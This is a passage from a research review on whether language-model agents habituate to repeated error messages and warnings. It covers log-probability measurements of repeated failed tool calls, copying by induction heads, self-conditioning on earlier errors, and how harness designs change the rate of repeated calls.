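Fixed text in the system prompt or tool descriptions is a poor test of habituation because it doesn't accumulate during a run. A harness that resends the whole history still includes this text only once per request, so the model reads the same number of copies at step 40 as at step 1. Warnings accumulate only if the harness adds them to the history as they occur, as block-and-warn does.

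### What each design can say about the k-th warning

None of the four studies gives $R(k)$ for more than one value of $k$.

| Study | What the model has met before it responds | What this says about $R(k)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The same action three or six times | One average over both, with no value for a first occurrence |
| *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* | One inserted fault | $R(1)$ only, with separate rates for noticing and for changing the next action |
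| Elkoussy and Perez | Any number of warnings | One average over every $k$, and only an identical repeat counts as a failure to respond |
| Li | Usually one fault, sometimes with a standing warning | $R(1)$ in recent models, with the wording varied and $k$ held fixed |

One of the twelve faults in Li's sandbox is an outage, in which the service returns the same error every time and the correct response is to stop and report it. Counting the calls an agent makes before it gives up would show how it responds each time the error occurs, but the published results cover duplicates and task success, not the number of attempts.

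The fault-insertion layer of *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* could be adapted more directly, by inserting the same kind of error at several scheduled points in a run instead of once. The errors would appear whether or not the agent had dealt with the earlier ones, which would avoid the selection problem. A comparison group would reach the last error after the same number of steps but without the earlier errors, so a longer context could not explain any difference between the groups. In half of the runs, the earlier errors would turn out not to matter, to separate habituation from reasonable discounting.

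Such a test would not have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 91% at the first error to 81% at the fifth, with the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, (0.91 \times 0.09 + 0.81 \times 0.19)}{0.10^2} \approx 185$$

independent runs at each of the two points. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* already has 936 trials with explicit errors, although they come from only 24 tasks, and runs of the same task resemble each other, so the real number would be higher.

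Counting actions would still miss small changes. If four earlier errors raise the probability of a bad retry from 1% to 5%, the agent will do something else in 95 runs out of 100, and a test of this size would often miss the increase. Measuring the probability the model assigns to the failed call avoids this problem, because it shows the change even with one frozen history.

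## How a recorded failure changes the chance of repeating it

An agent's behaviour changes only when one possible action becomes more likely than another, but the probabilities can shift well before that. Gumaan, who recorded the loop with the report file, measured how the probability of a failed call changes once the harness adds the call and its error message to the context. The failed call became more likely in all six small models tested.

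### Corrective gain and its two parts

Let $\ell(c)$ be the log-probability that a model writes the failed call when its context is $c$. Gumaan defines the corrective gain of a failure record as

$$G = \ell(\text{before}) - \ell(\text{error}),$$

where "before" is the context just before the attempt, and "error" is the same context followed by the failed call and its error message. A positive gain means that the record made the failed call less likely, which is what a harness shows errors for. A negative gain means that the record made it more likely.

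The record adds the text of the call and also the news that the call failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan scored the same call after a neutral reply, "Call recorded.", which doesn't reveal whether the call worked. Adding and subtracting the neutral score gives

$$-G = \underbrace{\ell(\text{neutral}) - \ell(\text{before})}_{\text{copying term}} + \underbrace{\ell(\text{error}) - \ell(\text{neutral})}_{\text{meaning term}}.$$

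The copying term is how much having the call in the context changes the chance that the model repeats it. The meaning term is the further change when the call returns an error message instead of the neutral reply. If a model uses error messages to avoid repeating failed calls, its meaning term should be well below zero.

These quantities are in nats. A rise of $x$ nats multiplies a probability by $e^x$, so one nat is a factor of about 2.7 and three nats is a factor of about 20. When the call is unlikely both before and after the change, its odds change by nearly the same factor. A call's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time, so long calls can show larger changes than short ones. Gumaan therefore also reports the change per token.

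### Results in six small models

The main tests used a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars, messages and unit conversion. Gumaan created the mistakes by taking correct calls and breaking each in one of eight ways, such as dropping a required argument, calling `find_contacts` when the tool is `find_contact`, or writing a date as "September 19, 2026" when the tool expects 2026-09-19. Every model could then face the same mistakes, whereas larger models generating their own calls would have made rarer and harder ones. Each test used a fixed history, and the models only scored the calls, so sampling added no randomness.

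| Model | Parameters | Rise in log-probability (nats) | Copying term | Meaning term | Repeat probability, before and after | Greedy decoding repeats the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14B | 23.9 | 21.7 | 2.2 | 0.14 → 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.36B | 18.6 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 0.12 → 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49B | 13.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 0.01 → 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.60B | 21.5 | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0% |
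| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24B | 12.4 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71B | 13.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 | 0.05 → 0.48 | 27% |

(For Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B the two terms don't add up exactly to the rise.)

The average rise is 17.4 nats, or 1.03 nats per token, which multiplies the probability of each token by about 2.8. The copying term accounts for 83% of the rise. The meaning term is positive in every model, so the error message made the failed call slightly more likely than the neutral reply did. Gumaan attributes this to error messages usually naming the tool and the faulty argument again.

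Gumaan also tested three of the models on short Python functions with a single bug, using error text from the Python interpreter. The average rise was 73.6 nats, but functions are much longer than tool calls, and the rise per token was again about one nat. The meaning term was slightly negative this time; for SmolLM2-360M, it was −0.67 nats, compared with a copying term of 71 nats. The models seem to respond to a Python error, but far too weakly to offset the effect of the recorded code.

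The repeat probability in the table compares the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. It rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average. The correct call, which shares most of its text with the failed one, also gained 4.3 nats, but the failed call gained about 13 nats more than that. The rise therefore doesn't just reflect everything in the context becoming more likely.

The repeat probability of 0.54 covers only these four calls, and a model can write many other things, so it doesn't imply that an agent would repeat the failed call half the time. With greedy decoding, the models would have written the failed call again on 19% of items. Almost all of these cases come from the three SmolLM2 models. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B would never have repeated the call, although the recorded failure made it far more probable for them too.

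A rise of 17.4 nats multiplies a probability by about 35 million. Since no probability can exceed one, the failed calls must have started with a geometric mean probability below one in 35 million. Most of the failed calls in the test were therefore mistakes that these models would almost never have made on their own.

### Two and three recorded failures

For SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gumaan also wrote the same failure into the history two or three times. Compared with one recorded failure, two raised the log-probability of the call by 3.33 nats on average (a factor of about 28), and three raised it by 4.03 (a factor of about 56). The history was otherwise the same, so selection can't explain the rise here, though it can in transcripts.

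Most of the effect comes from the first record, which added 18.9 nats to the log-probability in these two models. The second added 3.33 and the third only 0.70, though the third record's effect differed widely between the models (0.23 for SmolLM2-135M and 1.17 for Qwen2.5-0.5B). Some levelling off is unavoidable because the log-probability can't rise above zero.

The agent becomes more likely to repeat the call each time the error appears, which could look like habituation in a transcript. But habituation can only remove a response that the error produced in the first place. Gumaan's data show roughly how large that response was, because the study also scored each call after a reply that reported success. The success reply used the call's own arguments, so it matches the error message more closely than "Call recorded." does.

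In SmolLM2-135M, reporting a failure instead of a success lowered the log-probability of the call by 0.54 nats. Eliminating that effect would have made the call 1.7 times as likely, but the second failure made it 21 times as likely. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, reporting a failure instead of a success raised the log-probability by 2.90 nats, so there was no drop for repetition to eliminate. The rise with repetition must therefore come mostly from a growing tendency to copy the recorded call. None of the other four models showed a clear drop in log-probability when a failure was reported instead of a success.

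This leaves open whether a model that does respond to errors would respond less to the fifth error than to the first. Suppose that in some larger model, one error lowers the log-probability of the failed call by 2 nats, and that this log-probability rises by 3 nats when the same failure happens again. Two different changes could produce that rise. The recorded call's upward effect might have grown by 3 nats while the error's downward effect stayed at 2. Or the upward effect might have grown by only 1 nat while the downward effect disappeared.

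To tell them apart, a researcher needs the meaning term at each count, and Gumaan reports it only for a single failure. One way to define it is

$$m_k = \ell(k \text{ errors}) - \ell(k-1 \text{ errors, then a neutral reply}),$$

where both histories contain the failed call $k$ times. The copies of the call are then equal in number, and only the latest reply differs. Habituation predicts that $m_k$ starts clearly below zero and moves towards zero as $k$ grows. If copying alone causes the repeats, $m_k$ stays about the same while the log-probability of the call rises. Gumaan estimates that measurements of this type need only a few hundred passes through a model, so the experiment should be inexpensive for anyone who can run a larger one.

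### Changing how the harness records the failure

Gumaan tried several other ways of recording the failure on the same two models. Each figure below is the change in the log-probability of the failed call compared with the usual record, so a negative number means a repeat is less likely. The last row follows from the corrective gain, because deleting the failure restores the context from before the attempt.

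| What the harness records | SmolLM2-135M | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| The call with a shorter error message | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| The call with a longer message and a hint | −0.09 | −0.31 |
| The call with a message that quotes it | +1.31 | +0.10 |
| The failure placed before earlier successful steps | −0.94 | −0.82 |
| The usual record and a "do not repeat" instruction | +0.16 | −0.02 |
| The same failure twice | +3.06 | +3.61 |
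| The same failure three times | +3.29 | +4.78 |
| A different failed call | −15.71 | −11.71 |
| A notice that describes the failure without the call | −21.68 | −11.05 |
| A notice that only mentions a failure | −24.23 | −13.01 |
| Nothing | −23.92 | −13.91 |

Changing the error message made little difference. Even the longer version, which named the argument that the model should have used, had no detectable effect. This is evidence against the idea that the models repeat calls because the errors are unclear. It doesn't show whether new wording would revive a habituated response, because the history contained only one error, so there was no earlier message for the new wording to differ from.

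Quoting the failed call in the error message, as Python errors often do, gives the model a second copy to imitate. This raised the log-probability of repeating the call by 1.31 nats in SmolLM2-135M but had no clear effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B. A complete second failure had a much larger effect in both models. The effect may depend on whether the record shows the model making the call again, not just on how many copies of the call it contains.

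An instruction told the models that some earlier calls had failed and that they should change a failed call before trying again. It barely changed the probability that they would repeat the exact call. Moving the failure further back in the history made repetition slightly less likely, so recency explains only a small part of the tendency to repeat failed calls.

A harder objection is that any failure in the context might make any plausible call more likely. Gumaan tested this by recording the failure of a different wrong call instead. The scored call then lost 13.7 nats on average, most of what it had gained. Both calls were broken versions of the same correct call and shared much of their text, so substituting an unrelated call would probably have removed more of the gain.

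The notice names the tool and describes the kind of error, but leaves out the call. Across all six models, it removed 76% of the rise. A bare notice that an attempt had failed worked slightly better in the two models Gumaan tested it on, so the benefit doesn't come from a well-written diagnosis. The fuller notice may do worse because it still contains the tool's name, which the model can copy. These results fit the copying explanation much better than habituation, which predicts little change when the harness removes the call and keeps the cue.

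Length was another possible cause, since an error message is longer than "Call recorded." When Gumaan padded the neutral reply to the same length, the average meaning term fell only from 2.84 to 2.43 nats, and the copying term remained large.

### When the model chooses its own actions

To see whether any of this affects a working agent, Gumaan let Qwen2.5-0.5B attempt 24 tasks with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task. The study also added another remedy, a decoder ban, which prevents the model from writing a string that has already failed. The ban blocks only the last token of the failed string, because blocking the first would also rule out a corrected call that begins the same way.

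| Harness | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual record | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| "Do not repeat" instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Notice in place of the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Failure deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Usual record and decoder ban | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Notice and decoder ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Fewer repeats did not lead to more solved tasks. The ban reduced exact repeats from 31% to 8%, a drop too large to put down to chance, but the agent solved the same number of tasks as before. With the notice, it solved two fewer. With the instruction, it solved four more, although repeats did not reliably drop. According to one passage in the paper, the notice raised success and the instruction increased repeats, but the figures above come from the published results table.

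One reason is that this model often fails in other ways. In 18% of its actions it wrote ordinary prose where the harness required a call, for example announcing that it had cancelled a meeting without cancelling it. Another is that a new action isn't always better. In the task with the report file, when the ban forced the model to change its call, it added fragments of the error message as an extra argument. Gumaan also counted repeats after putting each call's arguments in a standard order, but a call with an added argument still counts as new under that measure.

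The notice did not help in that task either. The model wrote the same wrong call five times, even though the harness never showed it the earlier attempts. It must have generated the call afresh each time from the goal and the tool descriptions. The combined harness shows the same tendency more generally, since the ban was still triggered about half as often with the notice as with the usual record. So copying can't fully explain the loops, even in a model with half a billion parameters.

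Deleting the failure is a popular remedy, but it produced the most repeats. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends it, arguing that failed attempts contaminate later ones. Yang's main evidence is a coding agent that solved 76.1% of problems on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three. But the problems left after a first attempt are harder than average, which would produce a gap even without contamination. Yang also reports a larger gap for an agent that started afresh every time, which solved 49.5% within five attempts when the same calculation predicts 86.7%.

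Deleting the record of a failure might also do less harm with random sampling than with greedy decoding, because a retry from a clean context could produce a different result.

### Unlikely mistakes and the model's own

The deletion result seems to contradict the earlier measurements. When Gumaan broke calls on purpose, the models never wrote the failed call before seeing it in the record. But when Qwen2.5-0.5B made its own mistakes, removing the record led to many more exact repeats. The record apparently made the models more likely to write the deliberately broken calls, but made Qwen2.5-0.5B less likely to repeat its own mistakes.

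A follow-up study, *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026), supports that reading. It first reproduced the original result for SmolLM2-135M, then took the same measurements in Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello with eight models, including the original six. On constructed mistakes, the record raised the log-probability of the failed move by 1.38 nats per token on average. The effect was less consistent than with tool calls. Four models showed it clearly, and in Llama-3.2-1B the failed move became less likely.

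The effect depended on how likely the move had been before the attempt.

| Probability of the move before the attempt | Cases | Greedy decoding chooses it before the attempt | After the usual record | After a notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 652 | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Above 30% | 469 | 91% | 38% | 60% |

After the record, the log-probability of a failed move depended only weakly on its earlier value. The slope was 0.18, where 1 would mean that the model's preferences had not changed. Writing a move into the context seems to shift its probability towards a middle level, raising low probabilities and lowering high ones. Any change to the context would weaken the dependence on earlier values somewhat, but the slope was still 0.75 after the notice, so most of the weakening comes from the text of the move.

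For moves that the model strongly favoured, the usual record prevented more repeats than the notice did. This seriously qualifies the original finding, because an agent's real mistakes are usually actions that it favoured. It also makes the models look more responsive, but the error message may explain little of that. A neutral reply flattened the preferences almost as much as the error message did, with a slope of 0.24. The models may have been reacting to having already made the move, regardless of the reply's content.

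The original tool-calling results may show the same pattern. The largest rises, of 30 to 52 nats, came from calls that tried to write to a read-only file such as `system/config.ini`, which a model is unlikely to make when asked to save a report. The smallest came from nearly correct calls, such as those that gave one email address where the tool required a list. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rise for those calls was only 0.7 nats, indistinguishable from zero. Gumaan doesn't report how likely each type of call was beforehand, so this is an inference.

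Repetition had a similar effect in the games. In the three models that Gumaan tested for it, a second record of the same failed move raised the move's log-probability by a further 1.68 nats, making it about 5 times as likely. The mistakes were again constructed, and the study has no separate figure for moves that the model favoured. If a first recorded failure makes a favoured move less likely, it would be useful to know whether a second lowers its probability further or starts to undo the drop, because only the latter would look like habituation.

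### Larger models

The effect weakened with size in SmolLM2, the only family in the original study with more than one size. The rise shrank from 23.9 nats at 135 million parameters to 13.9 at 1.7 billion. The copying term nearly halved, meaning the larger models had a weaker tendency to copy. But the meaning term stayed at about 2 nats, so they were no better at using the error to avoid the call.

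A straight line fitted to all six models against the logarithm of their size reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, 22 times the size of the largest model tested. Leaving out one model at a time puts that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan gives the 37.6 billion figure mainly to argue against relying on it.

Training matters too, so model size alone is an even less reliable predictor. The games study tested OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, all with the same number of parameters. Before any instruction training, a failure record raised the log-probability of the failed move by 0.52 nats per token. After direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the rise was 0.12 and no longer distinguishable from zero. Gumaan had planned to repeat the test on a 7-billion-parameter model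 but did not have the hardware.

There seems to be no direct replication on a larger model, so the best evidence comes from related experiments. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters a history in which they appeared to have answered a science question wrongly two, five or ten times, always with the same answer. The more times that answer was repeated, the larger its share of the models' subsequent wrong answers. With two, five and ten repetitions, its share was 70%, 90% and 99% in Gemma-2-9B, and 64%, 72% and 77% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%.

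Nobody in those histories tells the model it is wrong, so the experiment comes close to measuring the copying term at several repetition counts. The results suggest that the tendency to copy a repeated answer keeps growing in models about five times the size of Gumaan's largest. Part of that growth may be reasonable, since a model has some reason to keep an answer it has given ten times without objection.

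In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) included much stronger models. They showed 11 models one or two failed solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 52% with no failed solution to 18% with one and 21% with two. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 89% to 88% with one and 86% with two, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99% with one and fell to 95% with two. These small drops were measured on only ten problems.

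Cheng and colleagues also tested some of the open models after telling them that the earlier solution was wrong and warning them not to copy it. Accuracy still fell well below its normal level on most benchmarks. This resembles Gumaan's finding that an accurate error message may not cancel the influence of the text it refers to. However, this test measured accuracy, which can fall without the model repeating the earlier answer, and the failed solutions often came from other models.

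Other studies have found different results on whether model size helps. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested models on a game of repeated choices with uncertain rewards. Gemma2 2B became more certain of an action the more often it appeared in the context, even when the action earned poor rewards, but Gemma2 27B did not. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes when their history contains more of them, and that increasing model size does not solve the problem. Both results could hold if larger models copy particular actions less but still use a history full of errors as a guide to how well they should perform.

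Larger models do repeat calls exactly. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash made the same call with the same arguments more than once in 30% to 45% of tasks when it planned one step at a time, often after a failed or empty result. When it planned further ahead, the rate was 2% to 6%. But the models of 7 to 35 billion parameters that Woo and colleagues tested mostly retried too rarely after a temporary error, which suggests that a recorded failure does not always lead a model to repeat the call. Neither result includes the probability of the call before the first attempt, so we can't tell whether a model that repeats a call is copying it or reaching the same decision again.

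## How repetition in the context acts inside language models

Researchers have found some of the mechanisms that repeated text triggers inside language models, although they have mostly tested ordinary words, trivia questions and arithmetic, not errors or warnings. Their work is relevant to whether a model could become habituated within a single run even though its weights never change.

### What a habituating system needs

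Fixed weights do not rule out habituation. Smart and colleagues build a minimal habituating system from two equations:

$$\dot{x} = \beta u - \alpha x, \qquad y = \frac{u}{1+x^N}.$$

Here $u$ is the stimulus, $y$ is the response, $x$ is a memory of recent stimuli, $\dot{x}$ is the rate at which that memory changes, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $N$ are constants. Each stimulus raises $x$, a larger $x$ shrinks the response, and $x$ decays once the stimulus stops. In a simple electronic version, $x$ is the charge on a capacitor, and the circuit habituates without any change to its wiring.

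In a version with discrete steps, suppose each warning adds 1 to the memory $x$, the memory halves between steps, and the response to a warning is $1/(1+x)$. The responses to successive warnings are 1, 0.67, 0.57 and 0.53, then level off at 0.5. If three steps then pass without a warning, the response to the next one is 0.89.

A system that habituates needs a record of recent input, a suppressing effect that grows with the record, and a way for the record to fade. The suppression has to be nonlinear. In a linear system, the response to two stimuli is the sum of the responses to each alone, so if responses are never negative, the first stimulus can't weaken the response to the second.

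An agent's context clearly contains a record of past warnings, because the harness adds every warning to it. It is much less clear whether anything in the model weakens its response as that record grows, or whether any such weakening would wear off during a pause.

### How a model copies text

The best-understood effect of repeated text is to make the same text more likely to appear again. Most current language models are transformers, which use a process called attention. To predict the next token, a transformer gives each earlier token a weight and mixes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Many units, called attention heads, do this in parallel, and the weights in each head add up to one.

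In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described a type called an induction head, which continues a sequence that the context already contains. Suppose an agent's context holds a failed call that begins `find_contacts`, and the model has just started a new call by writing `find`. Copying then takes three steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer has already passed information about each token to the position after it, so the position of `_contacts` carries the information that `find` came just before.
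2. The induction head looks for positions that follow an earlier `find`, and gives most of its weight to `_contacts`.
3. The head raises the probability that the model writes `_contacts` next.

Once the model has written `_contacts`, the same steps favour whatever came after it in the failed call, and so on to the end.

These steps don't depend on whether the call worked. This fits Gumaan's finding that the presence of the call explains most of the rise in its probability, whatever the tool returned. But the link is an inference, because Gumaan measured probabilities, not the activity of particular heads.

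Copying could also make an agent less responsive to warnings. If the agent has ignored the same warning four times, its context contains four examples of the warning followed by the agent carrying on. An induction head that attends to the earlier warnings would raise the probability of the text that followed them, so each ignored warning would make the agent more likely to ignore the next. In a transcript this would look just like habituation, but it depends on how the agent responded to the earlier warnings, not on how many there were. If the agent had acted on all four, copying should make it more likely to act on the fifth. A frozen-history test could check this by keeping the warnings the same and changing only the agent's recorded replies.

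### Loops with different internal causes

Xu and colleagues (2022) found that each time a language model repeats a sentence, it becomes more likely to repeat it again. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, saw the same effect in three models from Pythia, a family of open research models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also found that two repetition loops with identical text can have different causes.

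Researchers gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue with greedy decoding. It fell into a loop in 82% of cases. For each loop, they wrote a second prompt that contained only the looping phrase, twice in a row. Both prompts led the model to keep repeating the phrase, but the first was natural text, while the second already contained the repetition for it to copy.

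After natural text, the model's confidence was high from the first repetition, and most of its attention heads contributed a little to the loop. After the copied phrase, its confidence was low at first and became high at around the second repetition, and a few heads contributed most to the loop. Some of these heads also became active in the natural loops, but only once the phrase had appeared twice, so a loop can start and continue for different reasons.

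The same may be true of the loops in Gumaan's tests, which copying alone could not explain. A model might make the wrong call at first without copying, then repeat it by copying after one or two recorded failures. Nobody has checked this in an agent, and the Pythia models are small and were not trained to use tools.

One result comes close to the suppression that habituation requires. In the loops that began with a copied phrase, a few heads favoured a token that would break the loop, and these heads grew in number and strength with every repetition. The probability of continuing the loop kept rising anyway. Mahaut and Franzon say the role of these heads is uncertain. The heads also counteract the model's repetition of its own text, whereas habituation to errors would require suppressing the model's response to an error message.

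### Repeated words that lose some of their effect

More repetition can also make a model less likely to repeat a word, depending on where one measures the word's probability. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, wrote the same noun up to 30 times and measured the probability that the model would write it again. When the model had to continue straight after the repeated nouns, more copies made the noun more likely, and the effect levelled off at about 20 copies. When the start of a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", followed the repeated nouns, the noun's probability rose over the first few copies and then usually fell.

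Wang tested 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters in this second condition. The table gives average probabilities for five of them.

| Model | Copies at the peak | Probability at the peak | Probability with 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 0.223 | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 | 0.125 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 0.134 | 0.106 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10 | 0.058 | 0.042 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 30 | 0.101 | 0.101 |

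Wang reports that the decline appears in all 13 models, and in all 42 combinations of model, language and sentence in a follow-up with Spanish, Chinese, German and French. This is weaker evidence than it seems because Wang measures the decline by subtracting each word's probability at 30 copies from its highest probability at any number of copies, including 30. The result can therefore never be negative, and any unevenness in the curves makes it positive. The averaged curves are a better guide, and they turned down before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models and in 30 of the 42 combinations.

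People report a similar effect, called semantic satiation, in which a word seems to lose its meaning when they say it many times. Wang got the idea of repeating nouns partly from research on satiation and calls 55% of the individual curves "satiation-like", but does not claim that the models have anything like human fatigue.

The effect is not habituation either, because most of these curves rise first and 30 copies still made the noun far more likely than none. In four models that Wang examined more closely, the noun's probability was between 0.042 and 0.260 after 30 copies, but below 0.001 when the copies were removed or replaced with another word. Wang didn't test whether the effect of the first few copies returned after a stretch of other text.

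Wang also measured attention in these four models, using ten words. Each copy of the noun received less attention as the number of copies grew, but in three of the models the copies together received more. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, their total share rose from about 0.11 with three copies to 0.47 with 30, while each copy's share fell from about 0.037 to 0.016. A researcher who looked only at attention to the latest warning in an agent's context might therefore conclude that the model was attending less to warnings, even if the warnings together received more attention.

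Wang used single nouns, not warnings or errors. Still, only the second condition resembles an agent's situation, since an agent reads a warning and then has to write something else. A recurring warning may become easier for a model to quote while having less influence on its next action, but that would need a test with real warnings.

### Repeated claims that reach a limit

In other cases, more repetition stops making a difference. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave six open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters questions, each followed by up to 1,000 copies of a sentence asserting a particular answer. Some answers flipped almost at once, some flipped only after many copies, and others never changed.

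Hu and colleagues prove that the effect of the copies must approach a limit. A single attention head gives the idea. Suppose the question has a total weight of $A$ and contributes the information $a$, while each assertion has weight $w$ and contributes $v$. With $N$ assertions, the head's output is

$$\frac{A\,a + N w\,v}{A + N w}.$$

As $N$ grows, this average approaches $v$ but can't go past it. If $A$ is ten times $w$, the assertions make up 9% of the mixture after one copy, 50% after ten and 99% after a thousand, and further copies change almost nothing. The full proof has to handle many layers and weights that vary with distance, and it assumes an unlimited context window.

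As the number of copies grows, the gap between the log-probabilities of the asserted answer and the original one approaches a fixed value. If that value favours the original answer, further copies will not make the model switch to the asserted one. Hu and colleagues estimated this value from the models' internal activity and used it to predict whether an answer would change after 500, 750 or 1,000 copies. On average, these predictions were right 80% to 86% of the time, depending on the type of change. By 1,000 copies, 87% to 100% of layers had settled under a loose criterion, depending on the model and the questions, but as few as 34% had settled under the strictest one.

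The proof establishes only where the curve ends up, so it is compatible with the rise and fall that Wang found.

This study didn't use warnings or errors either, but its result suggests how researchers could wrongly conclude that an agent has habituated to a warning. If the total influence of a warning levels off as it recurs, the extra influence of each new copy shrinks towards zero. That looks like habituation if one measures what the latest copy adds. But the agent's response rate, $R(k)$, would rise and then stay level instead of falling, because the earlier copies are still in the context.

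A limit could also explain why some agents never respond. If a model strongly favours an action, even a long series of warnings may not be enough to make it change course. Its response rate would then be low from the first warning to the last.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Besides text repeated word for word, models also seem to pick up on the general quality of their earlier work, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* calls self-conditioning. In the paper, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

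When the history contained no errors, the largest models without a reasoning step (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100, whereas smaller models were less accurate than at the start. Larger size therefore largely solved the problem of a long history, but accuracy fell even in the large models as the share of errors in the history rose.

Simple copying can't fully explain this, since the correct total changes from turn to turn and repeating an old one would rarely help or look plausible. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will continue an error-filled history with more errors. The experiment is consistent with this hypothesis but doesn't test it directly.

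Two changes removed or reduced the effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. Reinforcement learning may also have trained these models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped Gemma3-12B, which did not reason first, and keeping fewer turns helped more. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest value, but an agent that lost its early steps might forget what it had already tried.

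Self-conditioning isn't habituation to errors, because the history contained no feedback that the model's answers were wrong, so there was no cue to get used to. But it could be mistaken for habituation in a real run, where an agent that has made many mistakes has usually also received many error messages. If its next actions get worse, the earlier mistakes may be the cause, and the messages may still affect it as much as before.

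Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in published records of failed agent runs. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, which tests general assistants, resembled it, as did 33% in WebShop, which simulates online shopping, and 48% in ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. These figures are rough because the researchers included broad categories, such as overly long plans, and because, as they acknowledge, judging which steps in such a run are correct is partly subjective.

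### The content of the history and its length

Histories with more errors are often longer, so it helps to change the content while keeping the length fixed. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replayed recorded conversations with the same user messages but replaced the model's earlier replies with neutral ones. When the replacements were the same length as the originals, the average outcome still shifted by 0.26 on one set of tasks (Actions) and 0.14 on another (Database), but barely changed on a third, which involved turning data into text. The content of a model's earlier replies can therefore affect the outcome independently of length, though not in every task. When the lengths weren't matched, the effect on coding tasks was in the opposite direction from the effect on other tasks.

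*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), a follow-up to the work on self-conditioning, tested which abilities deteriorate over a long run. Qwen3-8B processed 400 short records without a reasoning step. For each record, it had to add two numbers, increase a counter by one, and say whether the record's code had appeared before. Over 20 runs, the counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half of a run to 0.011 in the second (counting only steps up to the first such error in each run).

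This wasn't a general loss of alertness, since the model missed 7 of 120 recent duplicates (codes repeated from 5 or 40 steps back) in the first half of the runs and 4 of 100 in the second. Many of the later errors were false alarms, in which the model called a new code a duplicate. These rose from 1 in the first half to 39 in the second. If the same thing happened with error messages, an agent might mistake a new error for one it had already dealt with. Its response to new errors would then weaken along with its response to old ones, whereas habituation should leave the response to a new error largely intact.

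By the second half of a run, however, the context was longer and held more codes that the model could confuse. Serval notes that the design can't separate these two causes. It does measure duplicate recognition separately from the rest of the task. In another of Serval's tests, when a block of irrelevant text came before each record, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs, but errors in handling the record itself did not clearly increase. An agent in a cluttered context might similarly lose count of its failed attempts while still making each call competently.

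Serval also changed a single value in the history, adding 10 to the counter in one of the model's own answers. In all 20 runs, the model carried on counting from the wrong number. When a short reminder of the correct count came before every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. The model may never have seen more than one reminder at a time, because Serval's harness kept its inserted blocks out of the history and may have done the same with the reminders. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model gets used to reminders that accumulate in its context.

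### Whether the effect of old text fades

Habituation also requires recovery. In the systems that Smart and colleagues describe, the memory of a stimulus fades by itself. But a transformer can retrieve a token from far back in its context as directly as a recent one, so nothing in its design makes old warnings lose their effect. Smart and colleagues therefore don't count transformers among systems with a fading memory.

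A model may still learn to give old text less weight. *DeLoop* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B in CodeGym, an environment for training agents to use tools. It took moments at which the agent had repeated an action, rebuilt the context in several ways and measured how often the agent chose that action again. When a note stated what the action would return but said that it had not been run, the agent chose it 29.0% of the time. The rate was 16.5% when the context showed that the agent had run the action, and 4.9% right after it had run. This reduction in repetition faded as more history built up.

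This measured effect fades over the course of a run, but the choice of test cases may exaggerate it. The test used moments when the agent repeated itself, and at those moments the agent was probably unusually likely to choose the repeated action.

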